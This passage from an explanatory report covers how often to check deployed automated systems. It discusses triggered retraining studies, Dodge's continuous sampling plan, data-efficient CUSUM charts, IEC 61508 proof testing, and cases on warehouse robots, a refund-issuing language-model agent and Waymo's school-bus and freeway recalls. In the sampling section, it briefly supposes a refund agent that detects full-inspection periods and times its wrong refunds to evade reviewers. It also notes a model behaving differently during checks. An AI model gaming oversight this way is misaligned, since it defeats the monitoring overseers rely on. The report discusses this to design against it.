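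An operator can't calculate a hash for a language model it rents. The nearest substitute is a small probe, such as the single letter that Chauvin and colleagues sent to each endpoint every hour. If the probe's result shifts, the operator can log the shift as a change and test the model.

Tests on a fixed schedule are still needed to catch changes that no release explains, such as the largest jump in Zara's scores. Tests run after a change also need to include scenes that the change shouldn't affect, or they will miss side effects like the one that made Waymo's cars pass school buses.

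### Letting a cheap signal start a deeper check

Some unlogged changes leave traces in data that the operator already collects. A plan can use those traces to bring a check forward:

1. Choose signals that cost little to record for every mission, such as hard braking, safeguard interventions and complaints.
2. Set an alarm threshold for each signal.
3. When an alarm sounds, review a small sample of recent missions.
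4. If the sample contains failures of a new kind, run the full check and decide on a repair.
5. Keep a calendar check for faults that leave no trace in the signals.

If the signals reveal 80% of the robots' harmful faults, the calendar checks have to find only the other 20%. The best interval between checks then lengthens from 4.5 weeks to ten, and the cost of checks and undetected faults falls from $8,944 a week to $4,000. Adding the signals saves money if their running costs, alarms and delays together cost less than $4,944 a week.

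Without the small review in step 3, every alarm would lead straight to a $20,000 check, and one false alarm a month would cost about $4,600 a week. Reviewing 41 recordings, the sample size calculated earlier for a fault that affects one delivery in 14, costs about $780 at micro1's price. With that review, one false alarm a month would cost about $180 a week.

Two studies have measured what such triggers save, although in both the trigger prompted people to repair a prediction model rather than test a robot. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used data on 1.35 million loans to compare ways of maintaining a model that predicts which borrowers will default. They trained the model on loans issued before 2010 and tracked its performance on nine yearly batches, from 2010 to 2018.

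Rahman and Tabassum's triggered rule calculates a drift score each year from changes in the loan data. If the score is low, the lender does nothing. If it is moderate, the lender recalibrates the model only if its predicted risks no longer match the actual default rates. If it is high, the lender retrains the model. They priced a retraining at 5 units and a recalibration at 1. They measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, which is 0.5 for guessing.

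| Policy | Cost over nine years | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.608 |
| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 |
| Update when drift triggers it | 12 | 0.641 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 |

The triggered rule achieved about 62% of the improvement from yearly retraining with 27% of the resources. One retraining and two recalibrations come to only 7 units, so the rule's total of 12 seems to include the initial training, which was not counted for the never-updated model.

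These prices cover interventions but not monitoring. To apply the rule, the lender has to calculate the drift score every year and find out which borrowers defaulted. The rule saves 33 units over nine years, so its advantage disappears if monitoring costs more than about 3.7 units a year, roughly three quarters of the price of one retraining.

The results are probably optimistic in two other ways. Rahman and Tabassum assumed that the lender knows every loan's outcome by the end of its year, although many borrowers default later. They also set the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they scored the rule, so a lender choosing thresholds in advance would probably do worse.

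The second study, *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2025), does count the time spent on alerts. It uses data from Stuart, a delivery company that forecasts demand in 32 areas of London for each 15-minute interval. At the end of each day, an automatic test compares the day's forecast errors in each area with a reference set of earlier errors. If they are similar, the day's errors join the reference set. If they differ significantly, the day's errors replace the reference set, and an engineer receives an alert and decides whether to retrain that area's model.

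Hu and colleagues evaluated this method on 19 months of data that included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The error below is a percentage, and lower is better.

| When the models are retrained | Average error | Engineer's hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 42.4 | 0.1 |
| Every six months | 30.5 | 0.3 |
| When the error passes a fixed limit | 28.6 | 13 |
| After an alert, if the engineer agrees | 25.4 | 12 |
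| Every day | 23.0 | 49 |

Alerts achieved about two thirds of the improvement that daily retraining offers over half-yearly retraining, with a quarter of the labour. The labour figures are based on talks with engineers, who estimated that it takes one minute to assess an alert and three to check a retrained model. Simply repeating the previous week's demand gave an error of 28.3, which was lower than the models' error under half-yearly retraining.

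The plan also included change triggers. The engineer retrained the models on bank holidays, at the start of school holidays and for the Wimbledon tennis tournament, without waiting for the errors to rise.

Stuart had two advantages that the robots' operator may lack. Actual demand is known by the end of the day, so the test could use real errors instead of a proxy. False alarms also took only about a minute each to dismiss, which mattered because daily tests at the 5% level in 32 areas would produce one or two a day even if nothing changed.

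### Sampling that tightens after a failure

The amount of checking can also depend on the results of the checks themselves. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan of this kind for production lines:

1. Examine every case until *i* in a row have passed.
2. Then examine only a random fraction *f* of the cases.
3. As soon as one of those fails, go back to examining every case.

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the share of cases examined in the long run. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the share is

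F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that *i* cases in a row pass. When failures are very rare, the term is close to 1 and the share examined is close to *f*. When failures are common, the term is close to 0 and inspectors examine nearly everything. Mayureesawan found in simulations that the formula is a very good approximation for runs of at least 2,000 cases.

Suppose the robots' language model can also issue refunds, and a reviewer can hold and correct a refund before it goes out. With *i* = 50 and *f* = 0.1, the plan works as follows.

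| Refunds that are wrong | Share examined | Wrong refunds that go out, as a share of all refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The last column never rises above about 2.2%, however bad the model gets, because the reviewers examine more cases as it gets worse. This limit holds only if they can correct a case before it does harm. When reviewers watch recordings of deliveries, any misdelivered parcels have already reached the wrong doors. The plan still directs the reviewers' time to bad periods, but it doesn't limit the harm.

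Under the plan, reviewers also take time to find a problem. If the share of wrong refunds jumps to 5% while they check one in ten, they will find the first wrong one after about 200 refunds on average, and about nine other wrong refunds will have gone out by then.

The 2.2% limit assumes that failures are independent and arrive at a steady rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without a steady rate the plan still guarantees a limit, but a higher one, which is 15% for the refunds. An opponent who knows when the reviewers are examining everything could reach this limit by issuing 50 correct refunds, then only wrong ones until a reviewer finds one, which takes ten on average. Nine of every 60 refunds would then go out wrong.

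Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case hardly realistic, because a machine on a production line has no such knowledge. A software agent might have it if it could see that its refunds were taking longer to go out. The operator can prevent this by delaying every refund by the same amount, whether or not anyone examines it.

The workload can also rise tenfold after a single failure. Under one later plan, reviewers return to examining everything only if a second failure follows within a set number of sampled cases. This avoids overreacting to an isolated mistake but gives less protection against a sudden fault, so in a further version reviewers also examine the next four cases after the first failure. Other plans have several sampling levels, so a long good record can reduce the fraction of cases examined from one in ten to one in a hundred.

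Dodge's plan corrects bad cases but never declares that the system has changed. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a related method that does, a modified CUSUM chart that skips some cases when things look normal. Its score can fall below zero, whereas the standard chart's score stops there. While the score is below zero, the operator examines nothing and adds a small fixed amount to it for each case that passes. Examination resumes once the score is back at zero, so stronger evidence that the system is normal leads to a longer pause.

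They proved that, with the same alarm threshold, this method raises false alarms no more often than a chart that uses every case, and that its average delay is longer by no more than a fixed amount, however strict the limit on false alarms. In their simulations, using half of the observations added little delay, and using a quarter added about six time steps. Skipping the same share at random did considerably worse. The proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. To limit the delay in the worst case as well as on average, the operator also has to cap the length of a pause.

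For the robots' chart from the previous section, the method is very close to Dodge's plan. When the score is at zero, a success lowers it by 0.0204. If each skipped mission adds back a ninth of that, the reviewers examine one mission in ten. After a failure, they examine every mission until about 54 successes have offset it. The main differences from Dodge's plan are that a second failure adds another 54 successes to the requirement instead of restarting the count, and that the chart raises an alarm when the score reaches 9.2.

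By a rough calculation, reviewers following the rule would examine about 20% of missions while the failure rate is 1%, and would detect a rise to 3% after about 1,150 missions. With a chart that uses every mission, detection would take 700 missions, and with one that uses a random 20%, it would take 3,500. At 1,000 deliveries a day, the operator would learn of the rise in little more than a day, compared with three and a half days under random sampling, which requires the same number of reviews while the failure rate is normal. The robots record every mission, so reviewers can apply the rule each night to that day's recordings, taken in order.

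*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) describes an earlier version that uses the operator's estimate of how often changes occur. The operator keeps a running probability that a change has already happened, which rises slowly while observation is paused. The operator resumes observing when this probability crosses one threshold and declares a change when it crosses a higher one. In simulations, this rule cut the number of observations before a change by up to 70% while keeping the detection delay within 10% of the delay for a detector that never pauses.

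### Diagnostics for most faults, proof tests for the rest

Industrial safety has a long-established division of labour between continuous and periodic testing. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment. Suppose the robots' depot has a cut-off that disconnects a charging battery if it overheats. The cut-off may sit idle for years, so it could be broken without anyone noticing. Its engineers would proceed as follows:

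1. List the ways in which the cut-off can fail dangerously, with a rate for each.
2. Add automatic diagnostics that detect as many of these faults as possible, for example by checking every minute that the temperature sensor is connected and gives a plausible reading.
3. Calculate the **diagnostic coverage**, the share of dangerous faults, weighted by their rates, that the diagnostics detect.
4. Schedule a **proof test** for the remaining faults. Once a year, a technician heats the sensor and checks that the power really goes off. This would reveal a switch that has welded shut, which the sensor diagnostics can't detect.

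HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses the simplified formula λT/2 for a safeguard's average unavailability, the share of time in which the safeguard would not work if needed. Here λ is the rate of dangerous faults and T is the time between proof tests. This is the same formula as λh/2 in the calculation of check intervals, applied to the safeguard itself.

With one dangerous fault per 100,000 hours and a yearly test (every 8,760 hours), the average unavailability is 0.044. If diagnostics catch 90% of the faults and staff repair those at once, only one fault per million hours stays hidden and the unavailability falls to 0.0044. Without diagnostics, the technician would have to test the cut-off every five weeks to match that.

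The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that include repair time. Repair time adds only about 0.0002 if each detected fault disables the cut-off for 24 hours, but the diagnostics provide no benefit if staff ignore the warning until the yearly test.

Proof tests can miss faults too. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a formula in which the faults that a proof test can't find stay hidden for the equipment's whole life. If the yearly test finds only 70% of the faults that the diagnostics miss, and the cut-off stays in service for ten years, its average unavailability is 0.016 instead of 0.0044. Testing every month would reduce this only to about 0.013, because the same 30% of faults would remain hidden.

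HSE restricts the simplified formula to safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year. The formula fits the battery cut-off but not the program that stops a robot for obstacles many times a day. If that program fails, the robot may hit something and reveal the failure long before the next proof test.

The operator would have difficulty claiming 90% coverage for the robots' learned behaviour in the same way, first because there is no list of faults from which to calculate the percentage. A temperature sensor can break, stick or drift, and engineers know roughly how often each happens. Nobody has such a list for a program that learned to recognise pedestrians, because its failures depend on combinations of light, clothing, movement and surroundings.

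Another difference is that the formula λT/2 describes a part that works until it breaks at a random moment, whereas a fault in learned software may be there from the first day and cause harm only when a particular input triggers it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* notes that the standard's measure is aimed mainly at hardware, and instead treats software as a series of trials with a fixed chance of failure each time somebody needs it. That suits a small, frozen program, but not a system that drifts, because its chance of failure changes.

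The operator could introduce faults on purpose, such as blurred images and disconnected sensors, and count how many the diagnostics detect. If they detect 90 out of 100, the 95% interval for the coverage is roughly 83% to 94%. At the lower end, the share of hidden faults is 17% instead of 10%, which raises the unavailability by 70%. The larger uncertainty is whether the introduced faults resemble those the next update will bring. An update can also change how well the diagnostics work, so a coverage figure for the old version may not hold for the new one.

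The periodic proof test may miss the same faults as the continuous diagnostics if the same team designs both. For example, if the team overlooks dusk or school buses, neither test will cover them. For learned behaviour, the operator should have different people write the periodic checks and should base some of the test scenes on complaints and other operators' accidents.

Dividing the work between continuous signals and periodic checks is easiest to justify for the simple parts of a robot, such as its distance sensor, brakes and motor cut-off. For the learned parts, the operator can record each known harmful change and whether a continuous signal, a periodic check or a complaint revealed it first. If continuous signals were first for seven of the last ten, the operator can roughly estimate that they catch 70% of harmful changes. That estimate is probably too high, because the record leaves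 out changes that nobody has found.

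## Deciding for a particular system

An operator can rely on spot checks alone when six conditions hold:

- The operator knows which version is running and when it last changed.
- The system works in much the same conditions from one check to the next.
- A fault does little lasting harm before the next check and the repair that follows.
- Failures are common enough to show up in a sample the operator can afford.
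- The system behaves during a check as it does in ordinary work.
- Somebody can act on a bad result.

When one of these fails, checking more often helps with unlogged changes and shifting conditions. It helps only partly with slow harm and rare failures, and it doesn't help when the check is unrealistic or the operator can't act.

### What a shorter interval can repair

A test result applies only to the version tested, so an operator who doesn't know which version is running can't tell whether the result still applies. Operators can't be sure of the version if a robot's files don't match the log, if scores shift with no log entry to explain them, or if a supplier may change a rented model without notice. Unlogged changes also raise the fault rate, which shortens the best interval between spot checks until continuous testing costs less.

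Stable conditions matter for a similar reason. The operator can measure stability by calculating the share of this month's missions that took place in a district, season or type of traffic that the last check didn't include. If the share is large, the next check should come sooner and has to cover the new conditions. A planned move into a new district needs its own test beforehand.

The operator should add the check interval to the usual repair time and ask what harm a fault could do in that period. More frequent checks reduce losses that build up over weeks, such as late parcels, which the company can refund. If a fault can injure someone within minutes, more frequent checks are unlikely to catch it in time, so the operator needs tests before release and runtime assurance.

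An operator can quickly test whether a check is large enough for rare failures by multiplying the lowest failure rate that matters by the number of missions in the check. If the product is below three, a clean result is weak evidence. For a failure on one mission in 500 and a check of 300 missions, the product is 0.6. Five such checks together would reach three, so shorter intervals help, but only because the operator pays to check more missions. At one failure in 100,000, spot checks by human reviewers would cost too much, so the operator has to score every mission automatically or rely on other evidence.

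If a check is unrealistic, running it more often doesn't solve the problem. The clearest sign is a complaint about a fault that the last check should have found. Another is that a model or a person can easily tell the checks from real missions. The operator then has to change the test tasks or score the system's ordinary work.

Whether anyone can act on the results is just as decisive, because neither spot checks nor continuous testing helps if no one can. An operator can check whether its last few bad results led to any changes. If they didn't, it should spend the money on repairs or on a way to return to an earlier version.

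### Warehouse robots with frozen software

Suppose a company runs robots that carry shelves around a closed warehouse floor. The supplier has frozen the software, the layout rarely changes, and a typical fault puts goods in the wrong place. A check costs $5,000, harmful faults occur at a rate of 0.005 a week, and each costs $10,000 a week until someone finds it. These figures and those for the customer-service agent below are illustrative.

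The square-root formula gives an interval of 14 weeks and a total cost of about $707 a week. A quarterly check costs only about $3 a week more. Continuous testing would have to cost less than $707 a week, including false alarms and the remaining delay. An engineer who spent one day a week on it would probably use up that budget, so the company should choose spot checks.

The weak point is the assumed fault rate of one in nearly four years. The company would need about 600 weeks without a fault to rule out a higher rate at the usual 95% level. After one clean year at one site, it can rule out only rates above 0.058 a week, and at that rate the best interval between checks is about four weeks. The supplier may have records from other sites. Wear and layout changes arise separately at each site, so a year without faults at twelve similar warehouses would provide the 600 weeks. Until it has such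 records, the company should check every four weeks, which costs about $1,350 a week if the assumed rate is correct.

At 14 weeks, the robots would also have an undetected fault about 3.5% of the time. The company can accept that for faults that misplace goods but not for faults in the emergency stop, which needs a separate proof test. It should reconsider the decision if people start working among the robots or the supplier starts sending updates remotely.

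### A customer-service agent on a supplier's model

A retailer uses a software agent, built on a rented language model, to answer customers and issue refunds. Each check costs $3,000. Harmful changes occur once every ten weeks on average, and each costs $50,000 a week until a check finds it. Checking about every 1.1 weeks minimizes the combined expected cost of checks and harm, at $5,477 a week.

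At those prices, automated tests may well be cheaper. Suppose the retailer runs a few test tasks every hour and completes a set each day, at $50 per set. An engineer spends one day a week on the tests, at $1,000, and investigates two false alarms at $500 each. The tests catch four in five harmful changes within a day. To catch the rest, reviewers periodically read 41 real conversations, at about $780 per review. The table is based on the assumptions that this review finds everything the tests miss and that the retailer schedules it at the best interval.

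| Harmful changes | Spot checks only, per week | Automated tests and small reviews, per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a week, or five a year | $5,477 | $4,170 |
| 0.02 a week, or one a year | $2,449 | $3,020 |

The two plans cost the same at about two harmful changes a year. Five a year is a high estimate if only the supplier introduces them, since the highest rates measured for rented models were around 2.4 changes a year, including harmless ones. But the retailer also edits the agent's instructions, connects new tools and adds products, and any of these can introduce a fault. The retailer should count its own harmful changes for a few months before committing to a large testing system. Starting with the automated tests is reasonable, because underestimating the fault rate costs more than overestimating it.

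Neither plan protects against a single very damaging action. If the agent can delete accounts or issue large refunds, the retailer needs a fixed limit on those actions and a person to approve anything above it.

### A robotaxi fleet with frequent updates

A robotaxi company can't get a useful interval from the cost formula, because the weekly loss from a fault depends on whether a car hits someone. The worst faults are also rare, and each update can bring new ones. These problems combined in 2025, when a Waymo software release led its cars to set off again while school buses still had their stop arms out.

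The 12 traffic citations in Waymo's recall report to NHTSA date from 25 September to 14 November 2025. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a monthly check covering 10,000 miles of ordinary driving would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. A check with many school bus encounters would have had a better chance if it recreated the situation in which a car calculated that it was blocking the bus.

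Outsiders found much of the evidence. A media report about a car in Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open its investigation on 17 October and the Austin school district to review video from its own buses. Bus drivers had not reported any violations to the district's police, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the faulty release, so at least seven of the 19 violations must have had another cause or not been linked to it.

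Waymo's own field monitoring caught the first known event, on 22 September, within about a week of the wide release. The company also paid each of the district's tickets on time, an officer told The Texas Tribune (2026), so someone there was handling them, though the safety engineers may not have known.

Most of the delay came after that first event. Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent repair 38 days later, on 30 October, and the last car received it on 17 November. All 12 linked citations came after the first event. Faster detection could have saved about a week, but quickly deciding to keep the cars away from school buses might have prevented most of the citations.

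Austin ISD's lawyers asked for such a restriction in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November demanding that Waymo stop driving for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon. They pointed out that five violations had occurred after Waymo's letter of 5 November, in which the company reassured the district about the software updates. These violations are weak evidence against the repair, because Waymo was still installing it when the last of them occurred. Waymo disagreed with the district's view of the risk and kept driving.

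In early December the district lent Waymo its car park and seven buses from different makers for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official told School Transportation News in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* that two or three more violations followed. A car park has no ordinary traffic, and a test there may not involve the remote workers who respond to the cars' requests for help. The car that passed a school bus on 12 January 2026 did so after a remote worker responded incorrectly to its request.

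Human drivers break this rule too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, according to the NTSB, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people do so before it decided on a recall. The comparison is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but less so to whether the company should leave a known fault uncorrected, because every car with the same software can repeat the mistake.

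#### Did the repair work?

By late January the Austin count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026). There were four more violations in ten weeks, after 19 in the first twelve or so. Excluding three weeks for school holidays, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about ten more. The rate probably fell, but violations continued.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. But the period after the repair may cover nearly a year, so it could include most of the incidents even if the weekly rate dropped sharply. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received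 no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or an officer at the scene. To settle the matter, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. It had asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had such encounters.

#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo acted faster when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), five cars did so in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and the Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. Seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and the committee imposed new restrictions within a day. Waymo began installing a repair on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests that the weakness was old and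 that tests after each change would not have been enough to find it.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway trips elsewhere too. If Waymo had agreed in advance to suspend freeway trips after two closed-lane incidents in a month, the trips would have stopped before 9 November.

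#### The decision for the fleet

A robotaxi company should test every release on the dangerous scenes, then install it on a few cars before the rest. While the cars are in service, the company should automatically examine every encounter with a school bus, construction zone or emergency vehicle. As with near misses, it should score these encounters using sources independent of the car's perception, such as school bus cameras and police tickets.

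Spot checks are still useful, mainly for testing the whole service, including the remote workers. But the company can't rely on them to find a fault that appears once in a million miles. When the company finds such a fault, it needs to be able to restrict the service the same day, by hour, district or type of road, while engineers look for the cause.

### Writing the decision down

The operator should write down the decision before the results come in, when nobody yet has a reason to argue about a particular alarm. One page is usually enough. The entries below are examples for the three systems.

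| Entry | Warehouse robots | Customer-service agent | Robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Four weeks, later a quarter | Test tasks hourly; real conversations weekly | All dangerous encounters as they occur; whole service monthly |
| Change triggers | New layout, load or software | New model, instruction, tool or host | Every release; new city or road type |
| Sample | 150 recorded trips | Fixed and fresh tasks; 41 conversations | Every encounter with a bus or closed lane |
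| Alarm limit | One failure of a new kind | Limit set for two false alarms a week | One illegal pass prompts a review; two in a month, a restriction |
| Who may stop it | Shift supervisor | Duty manager, who passes chats to staff | Duty safety officer |
| Longer interval or less testing | 600 site-weeks without a fault | Fewer than two harmful changes a year | Months of clean encounters, for the monthly check only |
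| Shorter interval or more testing | Any fault without a logged cause | A fault that customers report first | Any repeat of a repaired fault |

Whoever sets the sample size should write down the reason for it. For example, if a fault affects one trip in 50, a sample of 150 trips has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If a later manager cuts the sample to 50 trips to save money, they can see from the note that the chance falls to 64%.

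The person authorized to stop the system has to be on duty whenever it runs and must be able to stop it without a sales manager's approval. The plan should also let that person take a smaller step than a complete shutdown, such as closing one district, because people hesitate to take drastic action on uncertain evidence. Restarting can require more signatures than stopping. A US defence checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that shows unintended behaviour. It also recommends monitoring the people who work with the system for errors and loss of skill, which would apply to remote workers and reviewers.

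NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), though written for an investigation, is a good model for the records that support the plan. For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of the incident, which software version was running, whether it restricted the vehicle afterwards, and what it did before returning the vehicle to the road. For each relevant change to the system, NHTSA asked for the date, the reason, the versions before and after, and the vehicles affected. An operator that records these facts as events happen can calculate its detection delay and fault rate, and won't have to reconstruct the facts when a regulator asks.

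An operator should be able to answer some questions the same day. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times the district requested and whether it had a suitable repair. A written plan would name the person who decides and the evidence that person needs.

### Signs that the plan is failing

If an outsider reports a fault before the operator's own checks find it, that may be bad luck, since customers notice and bus cameras record things that no test includes. If this happened with most of the past year's harmful faults, the checks are too infrequent or test the wrong things. Testing more often fixes only the first problem, so the operator should first rerun the check on a version that has the reported fault. If the check still misses it, the test tasks need to change.

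**If the checks never find anything**, the system may be sound, or the checks may be unable to reveal a fault. The retailer expects 0.1 harmful changes a week. If that estimate is right and the checks work, the chance of finding nothing in 30 weeks is only 5%. After 30 weeks without a finding, the retailer can plant a known fault, such as an outdated refund policy, in a test copy of the agent without telling the reviewers. If they find it, the retailer has reason to lower its estimate of the fault rate and test less, but if they miss it, the lack of earlier findings is only weak evidence that the agent is sound.

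**Signs of problems reach people who can't use them.** A traffic ticket for passing a school bus is also a test result, but the accounts department's job is just to pay it. The operator should list every source of bad news, including fines, refunds, insurance claims and remote workers' notes, and send a copy of each item to the person who reads the alarms.

**Staff may loosen the rules after bad results.** They may raise an alarm limit the week after the alarm sounded, postpone a check because the fleet is busy, or carry the same finding from one meeting to the next. Each step can have a good reason. The operator can keep track of these steps by logging every change to the plan as it would a software change, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it.

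**When a repaired fault returns**, the operator has often declared success too early. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without one would have been fair evidence that the repair had helped. Showing that the rate had fallen by at least 90% would have taken about 20 weeks without a violation. An operator that restarts a suspended service sooner should be ready to reimpose the restriction and should set a lower alarm limit until the 20 weeks are over.
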